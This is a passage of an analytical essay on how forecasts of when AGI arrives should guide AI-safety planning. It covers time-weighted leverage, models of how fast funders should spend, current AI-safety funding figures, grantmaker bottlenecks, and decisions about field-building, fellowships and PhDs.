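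The invented leverages of 3, 2 and 1 give nearly the same answer. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, half of the total weight falls before the 35th percentile. If leverage fell more steeply, the date would be earlier. The pessimist's figures would put it well after the median.

Planning for an earlier percentile also shrinks some disagreements. Forecasters A and B, from the table at the start, have medians twenty years apart, but their 30th percentiles are about five years apart, at ten years from now for A and about fifteen for B.

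Karnofsky used a default of ten to fifteen years, partly because he thought leverage was especially high if AGI arrived in roughly that period, as he wrote in a comment under *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. In 2021 he estimated the chance of AGI at just over 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Work would therefore have to do almost four times as much good if AGI arrived before 2036 as if it arrived between 2036 and 2060 for the earlier period to deserve equal weight. He gave no number for leverage, so we can't tell whether he thought the difference was that large.

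He also didn't choose the earliest date he could imagine, which would have been too soon for many new grants to take effect. Four years later, MacAskill and Taylor similarly suggested that funders plan for scenarios close to 2035.

A default like this is easy to use, but the right date to plan for varies a lot from person to person. Delaney thinks people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and school pupils on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. A reader of his essay suggested a table giving a rough rating of high, medium or low for the leverage of specific kinds of work in each period. This would at least show which work is useful at every date.

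### If everyone plans for the same date

Leverage depends on what other people are doing. If everyone in AI safety used the weights in the first table and chose the heaviest period, they would all prepare for the middle one and neglect the others. If they all prepared for early AGI instead because they thought it was neglected, it would no longer be neglected.

The usual reply is that a field can hold a portfolio, with some people preparing for each date. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* makes the same point about other dangers, using climate change and asteroids to argue that a balanced portfolio has to divide resources across time frames. The weights show how to divide them. Suppose that the leverages of 3, 2 and 1 hold when each period gets a third of the field's work, and that doubling the work on a period halves the good done by the next unit of work. The best division then matches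 the shares of weight, with 33% of the work aimed at early AGI, 44% at the middle period and 22% at late AGI.

Now suppose that 70% of the field is preparing for early AGI, 20% for the middle period and 10% for late AGI. After allowing for probability, one more person adds 0.29 units by joining the first group and 1.33 by joining either of the others. A newcomer who looked only at the original leverages would join the first group, which is the most crowded, and do less than a quarter as much good as they would in either of the others.

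In *Broad timelines*, Ord argues that governments, academics and civil society should do much more to prepare for early AGI. But he worries that people already working on AI risk may have gone too far, and are betting on early arrival rather than hedging against it. Hedging would mean giving an early date somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, also had the impression that people give medium and long timelines too little priority.

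These are impressions, and Ord admits that the full portfolio is hard to see. He mostly notices that people call for short-timeline work much more often than for long-timeline work. Delaney thought it would be interesting to analyse how the field's effort is divided. Until somebody does, a newcomer can't use the portfolio argument to work out which group is too small. The argument is more useful to a funder that pays for much of the field and can review its own grants.

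Ord also expects some slow projects to be worth the risk, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. It can lose much of its value and still be the best. If the option that would otherwise be best takes five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance of early AGI. He points to Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income. More than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. This example shows that a slow project can achieve a lot, but it can't tell us how often that happens, because it is a single, very successful project and AGI did not arrive while it was growing.

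Preparing for late AGI can also sometimes wait. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2032, people can switch from short-timeline to long-timeline work then, when they will know more about what is needed. So resources for late AGI should go first to projects that take many years, such as founding a research field, and only later to problems that a larger community could solve quickly.

### With two to five years left

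If the early period means the next five years and its probability rises to 70%, with 20% for the middle period and 10% for the late one, a researcher with the original leverages should give early AGI 81% of the weight. But a funder who already pays for every good project that can start quickly might have a leverage of only 0.5 in the early period, 2 in the middle and 1 in the late one. That funder should give early AGI 41% of the weight and the middle period 47%. So even someone who thinks AGI will very probably come within five years may do more good by putting extra money into slower projects, which affects how fast a funder should spend.

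Karnofsky's old default of ten to fifteen years would now fall in the later part of the distribution, so using it would no longer be a way to prepare for an early date. A grantmaker who kept using it would be planning for an outcome they thought unlikely, in which they probably had less leverage.

Leverage also changes as a date approaches. The end of 2027 was almost two years away when Forethought published its note, and is now about thirteen months away. Few new research projects could start and finish in that time, so in that scenario the most leverage belongs to people who already work inside AI companies or governments and can change what they do next month.

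## How quickly a funder should spend

Money that is still unspent when AGI arrives may come too late to make it safer. But a funder who waits can invest the money and spend it later with a better idea of what AGI will look like. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, $1 billion becomes about $1.6 billion in ten years. Whether the funder gets to use the extra $600 million depends on when AGI arrives.

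### A simple rule

Suppose AGI has a constant hazard rate h, meaning that each year it has the same chance of arriving if it hasn't already. Suppose also that only money spent before AGI helps, and that the good done in a year grows with the logarithm of that year's spending, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. Let M be the fund today, r the yearly return on investments, and x(t) the rate of spending t years from now.

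The chance that AGI has not arrived by year t is e^(−ht). An extra dollar spent in that year does good in proportion to 1/x(t), and a dollar saved today has by then grown to e^(rt) dollars. Under the best plan, the funder can't gain by moving a dollar from today to year t or back, so:

1/x(0) = e^(rt) × e^(−ht) / x(t), which means x(t) = x(0) × e^((r − h)t)

In today's money, spending in year t is x(0) × e^(−ht), which adds up to x(0)/h over all future years. This total must equal the fund, so x(0) = hM. The same reasoning applies at every later date, so the funder should always be spending a fraction h of what is left. The investment return doesn't affect this fraction, because a higher return gives the funder more money later but makes each later dollar less useful, and with logarithmic returns to spending the two effects cancel.

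A median of m years gives a hazard rate of 0.693/m. The table shows the yearly rate at which a $1 billion fund should initially spend. In the last column, returns diminish more slowly (doubling a year's spending does 23% more good) and investments earn 5%.

| Median date of AGI | Hazard rate | Starting rate, logarithmic returns | Starting rate, slower diminishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years away | 23.1% | $231 million | $309 million |
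| 10 years away | 6.9% | $69 million | $78 million |
| 30 years away | 2.3% | $23 million | $12 million |

This is an illustration, and no funder should base a budget on it, but it shows that AGI timelines can matter a great deal. A funder whose median timeline shortens from thirty years to ten should triple their spending, even if they keep making the same kinds of grants.

If the hazard rate changes over time, the same steps give a starting rate of spending equal to the fund divided by the average wait for AGI, which can be much longer than the median wait if AGI might arrive late. Suppose a funder thinks the three-year and thirty-year rows are equally likely to be right. Their median is just under eight years, which would mean spending 8.9% a year if the hazard rate were constant. But their average wait is about 24 years, so they should start at only 4.2%. Much of this caution comes from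 the logarithm, which assigns a very large loss to having almost nothing left to spend in 2050.

### Two published models

The forum post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* treats all AI safety donors as a single fund, which decides once a decade how much to spend on research. Nobody knows how much research will be enough. If the fund has paid for enough by the time AGI arrives, people survive and can spend the remaining money on other good things. If not, everyone dies. The best schedule is the one with the highest total, over the next two centuries, of:

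(chance AGI arrives in that decade) × (chance the research done by then is enough) × (logarithm of the money left)

If the median forecast for AGI is 2050, the fund should spend at most about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, it should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% a year after that if AGI still hasn't arrived. If the median is a century away, it should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year.

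These rates vary less with the date of AGI than those from the simple rule, mainly because money left over when AGI arrives is still valuable if the outcome is good, and spending on research leaves less of it. In an earlier draft, where leftover money was worth nothing, the best schedule spent a much larger share of the fund each decade, and in some cases all of it. So a funder needs a view on whether charitable money will still be useful after AGI, as well as a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

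Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, gave leftover money no value. Their single funder divides spending between research and influence, which means some control over how companies and governments develop AGI. With x for yearly spending on research, y for yearly spending on influence, and a prime for the change per year, their main equations with Cook's best guesses are:

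- Money: M′ = rM − x − y
- Research: R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R
- Influence: I′ = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Research slowly goes out of date, while influence loses half its value in under three years unless the funder renews it. The factor c falls as more people compete for influence, until a unit of influence costs fifty times what it did in 2015. The chance that AGI goes well depends on research and influence, and follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve like the one in Delaney's argument. The best spending schedule maximises that chance, averaged over possible AGI dates, with a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes.

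The table gives the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much this improves the discounted chance of success compared with spending a constant 4%. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean that AGI would have had a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of going well if it had arrived in 2022.

| Median date of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (38% better) | 30% (39%) | 35% (12%) |
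| 2040 | 18% (18%) | 12% (15%) | 8% (6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (12%) | 10% (12%) | 5–6.5% (2%) |

For a 2040 median, the simple rule would have given about 4% in 2022, compared with 12% in the medium case here. Part of the difference arises because influence gets more expensive over time, so it is better to buy it early. Difficulty matters so much because of the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard and AGI is far off, the funder should save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but there is no time to do that if AGI is near.

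The model has about forty inputs, and Cook chose some of them in as little as five minutes. He later varied nearly all of them at random and looked for a spending rate that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year, much lower than most of the figures in the table. He ran few samples, so this result is also rough, but it fits the earlier finding that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive favours slower spending.

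Cook and Corlouer put actual spending in 2022 at no more than 3% a year, below every figure in the table. A funder who trusted the model could have concluded that spending was too slow without settling on a date for AGI. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated that a funder who went from near certainty in a 2039 median to near certainty in a 2027 one, and changed their spending to match, would improve their chance of success by 35–40%. Cook also estimated that a change of less than ten percentage points in the funder's confidence would gain them almost nothing.

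### What funders spend now

Spending has since risen quickly. The table uses estimates from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a forum digest from the summer of 2026. Some are rough. The figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is double its total for the first half of the year.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
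| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Four smaller funders | $16 million | $50 million |

The total rises from about $540 million to $1.8 billion, though it counts some money twice because funders give to one another. Under the simple rule, spending would triple like this if a funder's median AGI timeline shortened from thirty years to ten, or from ten to three.

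Coefficient Giving's own count is similar. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. (The $28 million mentioned earlier for 2024 covered only technical grants up to October.) The organisation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. That month may have been exceptional, since it had recently approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research group called Resolution.

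The post gives shorter AGI timelines as one reason for the increase, citing fast progress in AI and the revenue of AI companies. It also says that most of the work would be worth doing even if AGI were far off. So the expected date of AGI seems to have affected the size of the budget more than the choice of projects, much as in Karnofsky's account of his own decisions.

Whether $1 billion a year is fast depends on the size of the fund. Under the simple rule, an AI fund of about $14 billion should spend that much if the median AGI date is ten years away. If the median is three years away, a fund of only $4.3 billion should spend the same amount.

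### Too few grantmakers and projects

Both models assume that a funder can turn money into useful work as fast as they like. In practice, somebody has to find projects and decide which to fund. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving employee wrote in May 2026 that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If the organisation hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

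This kind of limit can matter more than the choice of spending rate. Suppose a funder with $1 billion and a three-year median can find only $100 million of good grants a year. Under the simple rule they should spend $231 million, but they can't. If their investments earn 5%, they will have spent about $415 million on average when AGI arrives. If hiring lets them double the limit after a year, the average rises to about $580 million. So the hiring is worth far more than it costs in salaries, unless the extra grants are much worse than the first ones.

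Someone who had made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted in the comments that the shortage was real. He named five established organisations that he thought could use another $10 million well. The fund hires people for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars to groups like these by fairly simple reasoning. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that works.

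The employee answered that a good organisation can go short of money for several reasons. It may want funders other than Coefficient Giving, or its extra projects may be useful but not useful enough to fund. It may also be waiting for someone to review it, which is the shortage he had described. He added that the new staff would spend much of their time working out which organisations should exist and persuading people to found them, and that this work takes far longer than judging applications.

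Both can be right. Giving more to existing groups, as the commenter suggests, would get more money out this year, and new organisations take longer to produce results. That makes it the better method if AGI is very close and the extra grants are nearly as good as the usual ones. But a funder who only does this will eventually run out of good ways to give, though Coefficient Giving says it still turns down many good proposals. Karnofsky had also warned against treating the amount paid out as the measure of success.

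It has also sped up its process, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Changes like these raise the limit without any new staff, though shorter investigations may let through more bad grants.

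### Work that money cannot speed up

Some research has steps that must be done in sequence, so extra money hardly shortens it and the start date matters more. If the hazard rate for AGI's arrival is constant, a five-year project of this kind has an 89% chance of finishing before AGI when the median time to AGI is thirty years, 71% when it is ten years and 31% when it is three. Starting two years late reduces those chances by about 5%, 13% and 37% respectively, in relative terms.

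This is a reason to start such projects early, but not necessarily to spend a lot on them. A project that needs $5 million a year for five years will not finish in one year if it gets $25 million at once. The funder can commit the money and leave most of it invested until the project needs it.

Cook and Corlouer tested serial research by making each unit of research cost more as the total grew. To their surprise, this raised the best spending rate, as did the opposite assumption that research gets cheaper. But even in the serial version, a rich enough funder could buy all the research in a single year. The model therefore doesn't capture delays that money can't remove, and its spending rates for a median AGI date of 2030 are probably too high for serial research.

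It also leaves out the possibility that spending changes when AGI arrives. A funder who pays for a successful campaign to delay AGI lowers the hazard rate and gives every other project more time.

### Money from other donors

A small donor has to consider what everyone else will give. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, the blogger jefftk (2025) imagined a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or give half now and half next year. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's income if given this year, but only 1% if given next year.

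If returns are logarithmic and the new donors appear, giving everything now does about 73% more good than splitting it between the two years. If they never appear and others give $1 million in both years, splitting is better, but by less than 5%. So giving early can make sense even if the donor isn't confident that new money is coming.

Under the simple rule, a large funder with the same aims as the new donors should count expected donations as part of the fund. If it has $1 billion now and another $3 billion (in today's money) is sure to arrive in two years, then with a ten-year median it should start spending at about $277 million a year instead of $69 million. With a three-year median, it should spend the whole $1 billion before the new money arrives.

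Much of the money donors now expect would come from Anthropic, whose seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledges were worth almost $80 billion at the last private share price, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). They were worth $112 billion at the price of the stock market flotation in November 2026.

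None of this is certain to reach AI safety, or to reach it soon. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's filing, the pledges are not legally binding and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. The founders also cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the flotation. Employees have pledged perhaps $23 billion more, which Anthropic will add to, but most of them have to wait until spring 2027. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund, but has set no timetable for paying that out.

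If a tenth of the founders' $112 billion went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving spends now. A hundredth would provide $112 million a year. Past fortunes give little reason to expect the money to be spent quickly. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones.

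Expected money can also disappear. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated the effective altruism movement's funds at $32.3 billion. More than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange went bankrupt less than three weeks later. A funder who had spent heavily, counting on that money, would have had to cut grants the following year.

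Early money may also shape what later donors support. New funders without much staff will probably begin with organisations that already exist, so a small grant that gets one started in 2026 could lead to much larger grants in 2028. Coefficient Giving gives this as its other reason for speeding up. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it thinks money is worth more to them now than in two years.

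In theory, that difference shouldn't last. A large funder who could do more good with a dollar this year than in 2029 should move money from 2029 to this year until the last dollar does equal good in both, after allowing for investment returns and the chance of AGI. A small donor would then gain nothing by giving sooner. The simple rule follows from this equality.

But the condition holds only if funders are able to give the money away now. Coefficient Giving can't spend more of its 2029 budget this year if nobody has time to assess the grants, and Anthropic's founders can't give away shares they aren't yet allowed to transfer. A donor who can find good projects without Coefficient Giving's help can therefore do more good by giving now, while one who needs its advice takes up some of its already scarce staff time.

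The source of funding can matter as much as its timing. Coefficient Giving said in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it could usually offer outside donors options two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants made by Good Ventures, its main funder. Some suitable groups, such as certain conservative policy organisations, were a poor fit for Good Ventures. Others wanted most of their income from other donors, so a dollar from a new donor could allow Good Ventures to give another.

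The organisation that made the estimate was asking for donors, and it didn't say how much of the advantage depends on giving soon. But it also admitted in the same article that Coefficient Giving had been slow to see how much AI progress was raising the value of technical safety work, and was catching up. That makes it unlikely that Coefficient Giving had already balanced its spending across years.

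### Spending with two to five years left

The simple rule gives a starting rate of about 14% a year for a median timeline of five years and 35% for one of two years. For a $1 billion fund, those rates are $139 million and $347 million a year. A funder who can find only $100 million of good grants should spend that amount in both cases and work on finding more.

Funders who plan to exist forever would have to change the most. If the median time to AGI is three years, a foundation that starts with $1 billion, pays out 5% of its money each year and earns 5% on the rest will have spent $216 million on average when AGI arrives. One that follows the simple rule will have spent about $560 million. Even the second foundation will have a lot left unspent, because it keeps some money in case AGI comes late.

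A funder may also have reason to hold some money back for the last few months before AGI. Cook and Corlouer considered a "fire alarm", when the funder learns that AGI is about to arrive. Being able to spend a tenth of the fund in the following six months improved the result by 36%, even though they assumed that money would do little for research at that stage because only a few people inside the leading company could do useful work. The reserve would be worth more if AI systems can do much of the safety research by then, since a funder could pay for thousands of them at once.

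That plan works only if somebody recognises the alarm and AI companies sell access to systems good enough for the work. A funder keeping such a reserve should try to agree on access beforehand, since a company close to AGI may want all its computing power for itself.

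## Training people and choosing careers

Field-building means bringing people into AI safety work and training them, and its value depends on how long they can work before AGI arrives. Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's grant in twelve days, but training a student to become an experienced researcher takes longer, even with funding.

Suppose a researcher spends a year mentoring students instead of doing research. On average this adds half a researcher to the field, because some of the students would have joined anyway and others never will. The new researcher starts after four years and works until AGI arrives. If AGI is T years away, the field loses one researcher-year of work and gains (T − 4)/2 researcher-years. The table also covers a short programme with a lead time of one year and outreach to school pupils with a lead time of eight.

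| Lead time | AGI in 2 years | 6 years | 10 years | 30 years | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 3 years |
| 4 years | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 6 years |
| 8 years | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 10 years |

With a four-year lead time, the researcher should mentor if AGI is ten or thirty years away and do research if it is two years away, so moving the forecast from thirty years to ten doesn't change the choice. That change matters much more to someone who works with school pupils, because a year of that work gains the field ten researcher-years overall if AGI is thirty years away and none if it is ten.

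### Early work and late work

The table treats a year of research as equally useful whenever it happens. Toby Ord argued against this assumption in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014). He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later, because early researchers may pick the wrong problem or one that others would have solved anyway.

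But some work is worth more when done early. A movement going in the wrong direction gains more from changing course sooner, and people who learn a skill early have longer to use it. Recruits can recruit others, so Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work. Research that takes many sequential steps also needs an early start, though he was least sure how much this mattered, since the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

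He concluded that people should first set the direction and build up skills, money and influence, which they can use on whatever problem turns out to matter, and do most of the work on specific problems later. He expected the best career advice to change over the decades in the same order, ending with specialist technical work.

This order makes sense whether AGI takes ten years or thirty, but people need a rough date to know when to switch. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. If AGI arrives in 2030 instead, about three-quarters of the time between his essay and AGI has already passed, and most people should have moved on to specific problems by now.

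Benjamin Todd faced this choice himself. Around 2016, 80,000 Hours, the career-advice non-profit he co-founded, told readers that it was a good time to start working on AI. Todd instead kept building the effective altruism movement, partly because its members could switch to another cause if AI proved less urgent. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026 that he almost wished he had followed the advice, because many who did now hold senior positions in research, non-profits and government. He may be thinking mainly of the people who succeeded. The early research also trained those who did it, so it was partly the kind of early work that Ord recommended.

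In the comments on Alex Lawsen's *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), Todd had already argued that work is worth more the sooner it is done. He estimated that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and, if timelines were short, would still be growing by 10–20% a year when the danger came. A year of community-building would then be worth 10–20% more if it were done one year earlier. His figure for current growth was about right. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field grew from 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year.

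If all work loses value at 15% a year, mentoring with a four-year lead time returns the equivalent of only 1.2 of today's researcher-years if AGI is ten years away, and 2 if it is thirty. At 20% a year, it returns less research time than it takes if AGI is ten years away. But Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, replied that people working just before AGI will have a much better picture of what it looks like. Experienced researchers may also become more useful as the field fills with juniors who need direction. A mentor therefore has to decide whether early or late research is worth more, and that judgment can matter as much as whether AGI is ten or thirty years away.

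### How long training takes

Many people start contributing in much less than four years. Asya Bergal makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, where her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), she reports that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved. She thinks short timelines weaken the case for working with school pupils, but that most other field-building still looks very good.

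MATS, a twelve-week research fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, pays a $15,000 stipend. It reports that it trained 446 fellows in four years, that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that about 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 current fellows and alumni of nine fellowships, gives a preliminary estimate that around 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. The two figures aren't independent, because MATS is one of the nine. Clay also found that more than 10% did another fellowship afterwards, so one short programme is not always enough.

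These figures don't show how many alumni would have entered the field without the fellowship. MATS reports that about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, so those accepted were probably strong candidates already. In an earlier MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. Fellows may gain more in other ways. When MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025, 30 of the 123 who replied credited the programme with a stronger CV and 24 with professional connections. Alumni chose whether to answer, so the replies probably make the programme look better than it is.

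A programme that reaches enough people can add many to the field even if its effect on each is small. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives the example of BlueDot Impact, whose online courses have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. Nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. That is almost as many as the whole field had in 2025 by the estimate above, so the two counts probably define such jobs differently. If the courses made each of the 1,000 just 10% more likely to join, they added the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. BlueDot has seven staff. If it had always had seven, each year of staff time would have added almost three people, compared with half a person in the mentoring example. But the 10% is only an illustration. At 2%, each year of staff time would have added about half a person, the same as the mentor.

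In 2023, Coefficient Giving tried to measure such effects by asking people in the field, or likely to join it, what had influenced them. Unprompted, 60% named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded among their four main influences. University groups came up most often, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%. This is good evidence that field-building can change careers, but it can't show how often field-building fails to, because the survey left out most of the people who took part in a programme and then did something else.

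Some trainees also go to work on making AI more capable. A MATS staff member replied in the comments on Bergal's post that alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one, and guessed that one typical new safety researcher offsets about a hundred new capabilities researchers, or perhaps only ten. Another commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew loosely out of early efforts to interest people in AI risk, and that this might outweigh all the good those efforts did. Bergal answered that anyone who blames field-building for these companies should also credit it with the movement that worries about them. She doubts that field-building sped AI up by much, and thinks that without it people would be less aware of the risks they face.

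This possible harm matters because an earlier AGI leaves everyone in the field less time to work. If AGI arrives one month sooner, a field of 1,100 people loses about 90 researcher-years. A few exceptionally able alumni of a training programme could do that much damage, even if nearly all the others went into safety.

### 80,000 Hours changes course

80,000 Hours cited the expected date of AGI when it changed its strategy in March 2025. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people work on AGI, while leaving its other advice online. This forum post called AGI plausible by 2030, while the website version, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025), gives "within the next decade". Both dates are reasons to act, but they suggest different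 advice for a student who needs six years of training.

Some readers objected to how 80,000 Hours had made its decision to pivot to AI. In *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a newcomer to effective altruism wrote that the change might be justified but was wary of how little openness and consultation there had been. According to the post, about 80% of new podcasts and other content would be about AGI.

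Another reader, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to broader advice if AGI turned out to be further away than expected. For example, it could switch back if yearly investment in AI fell below a set amount, or if models failed to reach a chosen benchmark by 2030. A public test would help because an organisation that has hired staff and built an audience around AGI may find it hard to admit that its timeline was too short. The test would help less for readers who had already left other careers.

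A thirty-year timeline would also strengthen the case for career advice that covers many causes. Ord valued people who could switch to whichever problem proved most important, and an organisation that gives such advice probably attracts more of them. On a five-year timeline, people would have much less time to switch.

By 2026 Todd was recommending different plans for people at different career stages. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he described three scenarios: AGI arrives around 2028 to 2030, bottlenecks delay automated AI research until the early 2030s, or progress stalls for decades. A new university student can do little in the first scenario, but ten years later, in an influential government job, they might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much. Todd therefore thinks most young people should prepare for a somewhat later scenario, even though AGI may arrive before they are ready,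 while established people can concentrate on the earliest one.

Todd also advises people to move quickly. *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (Qureshi, 2026) summarises his plan for getting into AI risk work within months, which involves taking a short course, approaching organisations directly, sending many applications and completing one project to show employers. He thinks people with no background in AI can move into operations, communications or policy jobs this fast.

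Training for such jobs is scarcer than training for research. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that programmes would train about 2,000 fellows for research in 2026 but only 300 for other work. A commenter on Bergal's post said that many programmes were shifting towards policy researchers, managers, recruiters and operations staff. The main fellowships already lasted only a few months, so shorter timelines gave organisers little reason to shorten them. MATS's main change in summer 2026 was to review applications centrally instead of leaving this to each mentor, which affects who gets in but not how soon they can start work.

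### Whether to start a doctorate

A doctorate takes three to seven years, depending on the country, according to *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*. Applicants can also wait almost a year between applying and starting. Someone who applies now could finish between 2030 and 2034.

In March 2023 Lawsen used Metaculus forecasts to show how to weigh such a delay. Forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive more than about six years later and a 9% chance that it already existed. If work after AGI is worthless, someone who delays their career by six years keeps 41/91, or 45%, of its value. The delay is worthwhile if it makes them slightly more than twice as effective.

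The next table applies the same idea to a five-year doctorate, assuming AGI has the same chance of arriving each year. It shows how many times more effective the doctorate must make someone for the rest of their career, compared with starting a research job now.

| Median date of AGI | If they do no useful research as a student | If they do half as much as in a job |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years away | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
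| 5 years away | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 years away | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 30 years away | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Lawsen thought a doctorate was usually more like a junior research job than more years of school, so the last column is probably more accurate for people who can study AI safety. He mainly argued that personal fit matters more than the date. The difference between 1.1 and 1.4 is small when a good supervisor could make one student several times more effective, while another student might be miserable and leave with nothing.

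The right choice also depends on the job someone wants. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave argues that people undervalue doctorates as preparation for leading research. He adds that most roles don't need one, and that a strong engineer learns faster in a good team. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* similarly says that strong software engineers can apply for some research jobs immediately, while people who could get into a top-ten machine learning programme would be on track to lead research.

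Tristan Cook, whose spending model appeared in the previous section, agreed that fit was important but disagreed that the date of AGI made little difference. He thought that as forecasts shortened, the level of personal fit required for a doctorate should rise and fewer people should start one. The table supports both views. Most candidates should make the same choice whether AGI is ten or thirty years away, but a few who would gain 20 or 30% from a doctorate should change their minds. Many more should do so if AGI is three years away.

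Todd agreed that shortening the median timeline from 25 years to 20 would make little difference, but thought the probability of AGI within ten years could matter a lot. He suggested that even if AGI is equally likely to arrive within ten years, in the medium term or much later, the community might put 70% of its people into preparing for the first case and 15% into each of the others, because it can have more impact if AGI arrives soon. If work also loses 15% of its value with each year of delay, a student who does no useful research while training must become about 2.8 times as effective to justify the training at a ten-year median, compared with 1.4 times without that loss.

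People can partly avoid the problem by keeping both options open. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) recommends that even people who would prefer a job apply, since they may not find one and would otherwise have to wait another year to start a PhD. Someone who applies this winter can decide next summer, with several more months of evidence about AI progress. Lawsen pointed out that leaving a doctorate is easier than getting into one. The option to leave helps only if the student sees AGI coming early enough to do something useful instead.

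### Training people while AI learns to do research

Newcomers may soon have to compete with AI systems that do safety research. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that half of the people who start studying or working on AI safety in the next year will always be worse at AI research than the best AI systems. By the time they can do what today's systems do, newer systems will be better. The commenter expected AI to outperform the top human experts by 2028 and would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

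Others replied that new people can use AI to learn faster and fill gaps in their knowledge. One also thought that people in AI safety do most of their good by explaining the risks and helping others respond, not through their research. The first commenter agreed that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications. But newcomers who can't contribute to research may struggle to find mentors, and a person who only manages AI agents may lose that job to another agent unless they understand the field well.

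Evidence from other occupations suggests that partial automation can make workers more valuable. Qureshi's summary gives Todd's example of radiologists, whose employment has grown even though AI is good at reading scans, because that task takes up only about a third of their time. Cash machines halved the number of staff each bank branch needed, but this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The total number of tellers rose for twenty years, then fell once customers could bank on their phones.

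If AI safety follows the same pattern, the value of a trained person will rise until AI can do the whole job, then drop. The rise may be brief. Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028, and someone who finishes a fellowship in August 2027 would have sixteen months to work before then. However, METR's October 2026 assessment implies that Anthropic still needed people for the most important parts of training a model.

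In the mentoring example, if AGI is six years away and the lead time is four, the new researcher works for two years and mentoring just breaks even. If AI tools triple what a person can do in those two years, each researcher-year spent on mentoring returns the equivalent of three of today's. If AI can fully replace the new researcher after one year, and the tools add nothing before then, each year spent on mentoring returns only half a year. So anyone considering mentoring needs to estimate when trained people will stop being useful, which may be well before AGI.

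### Training with two to five years left

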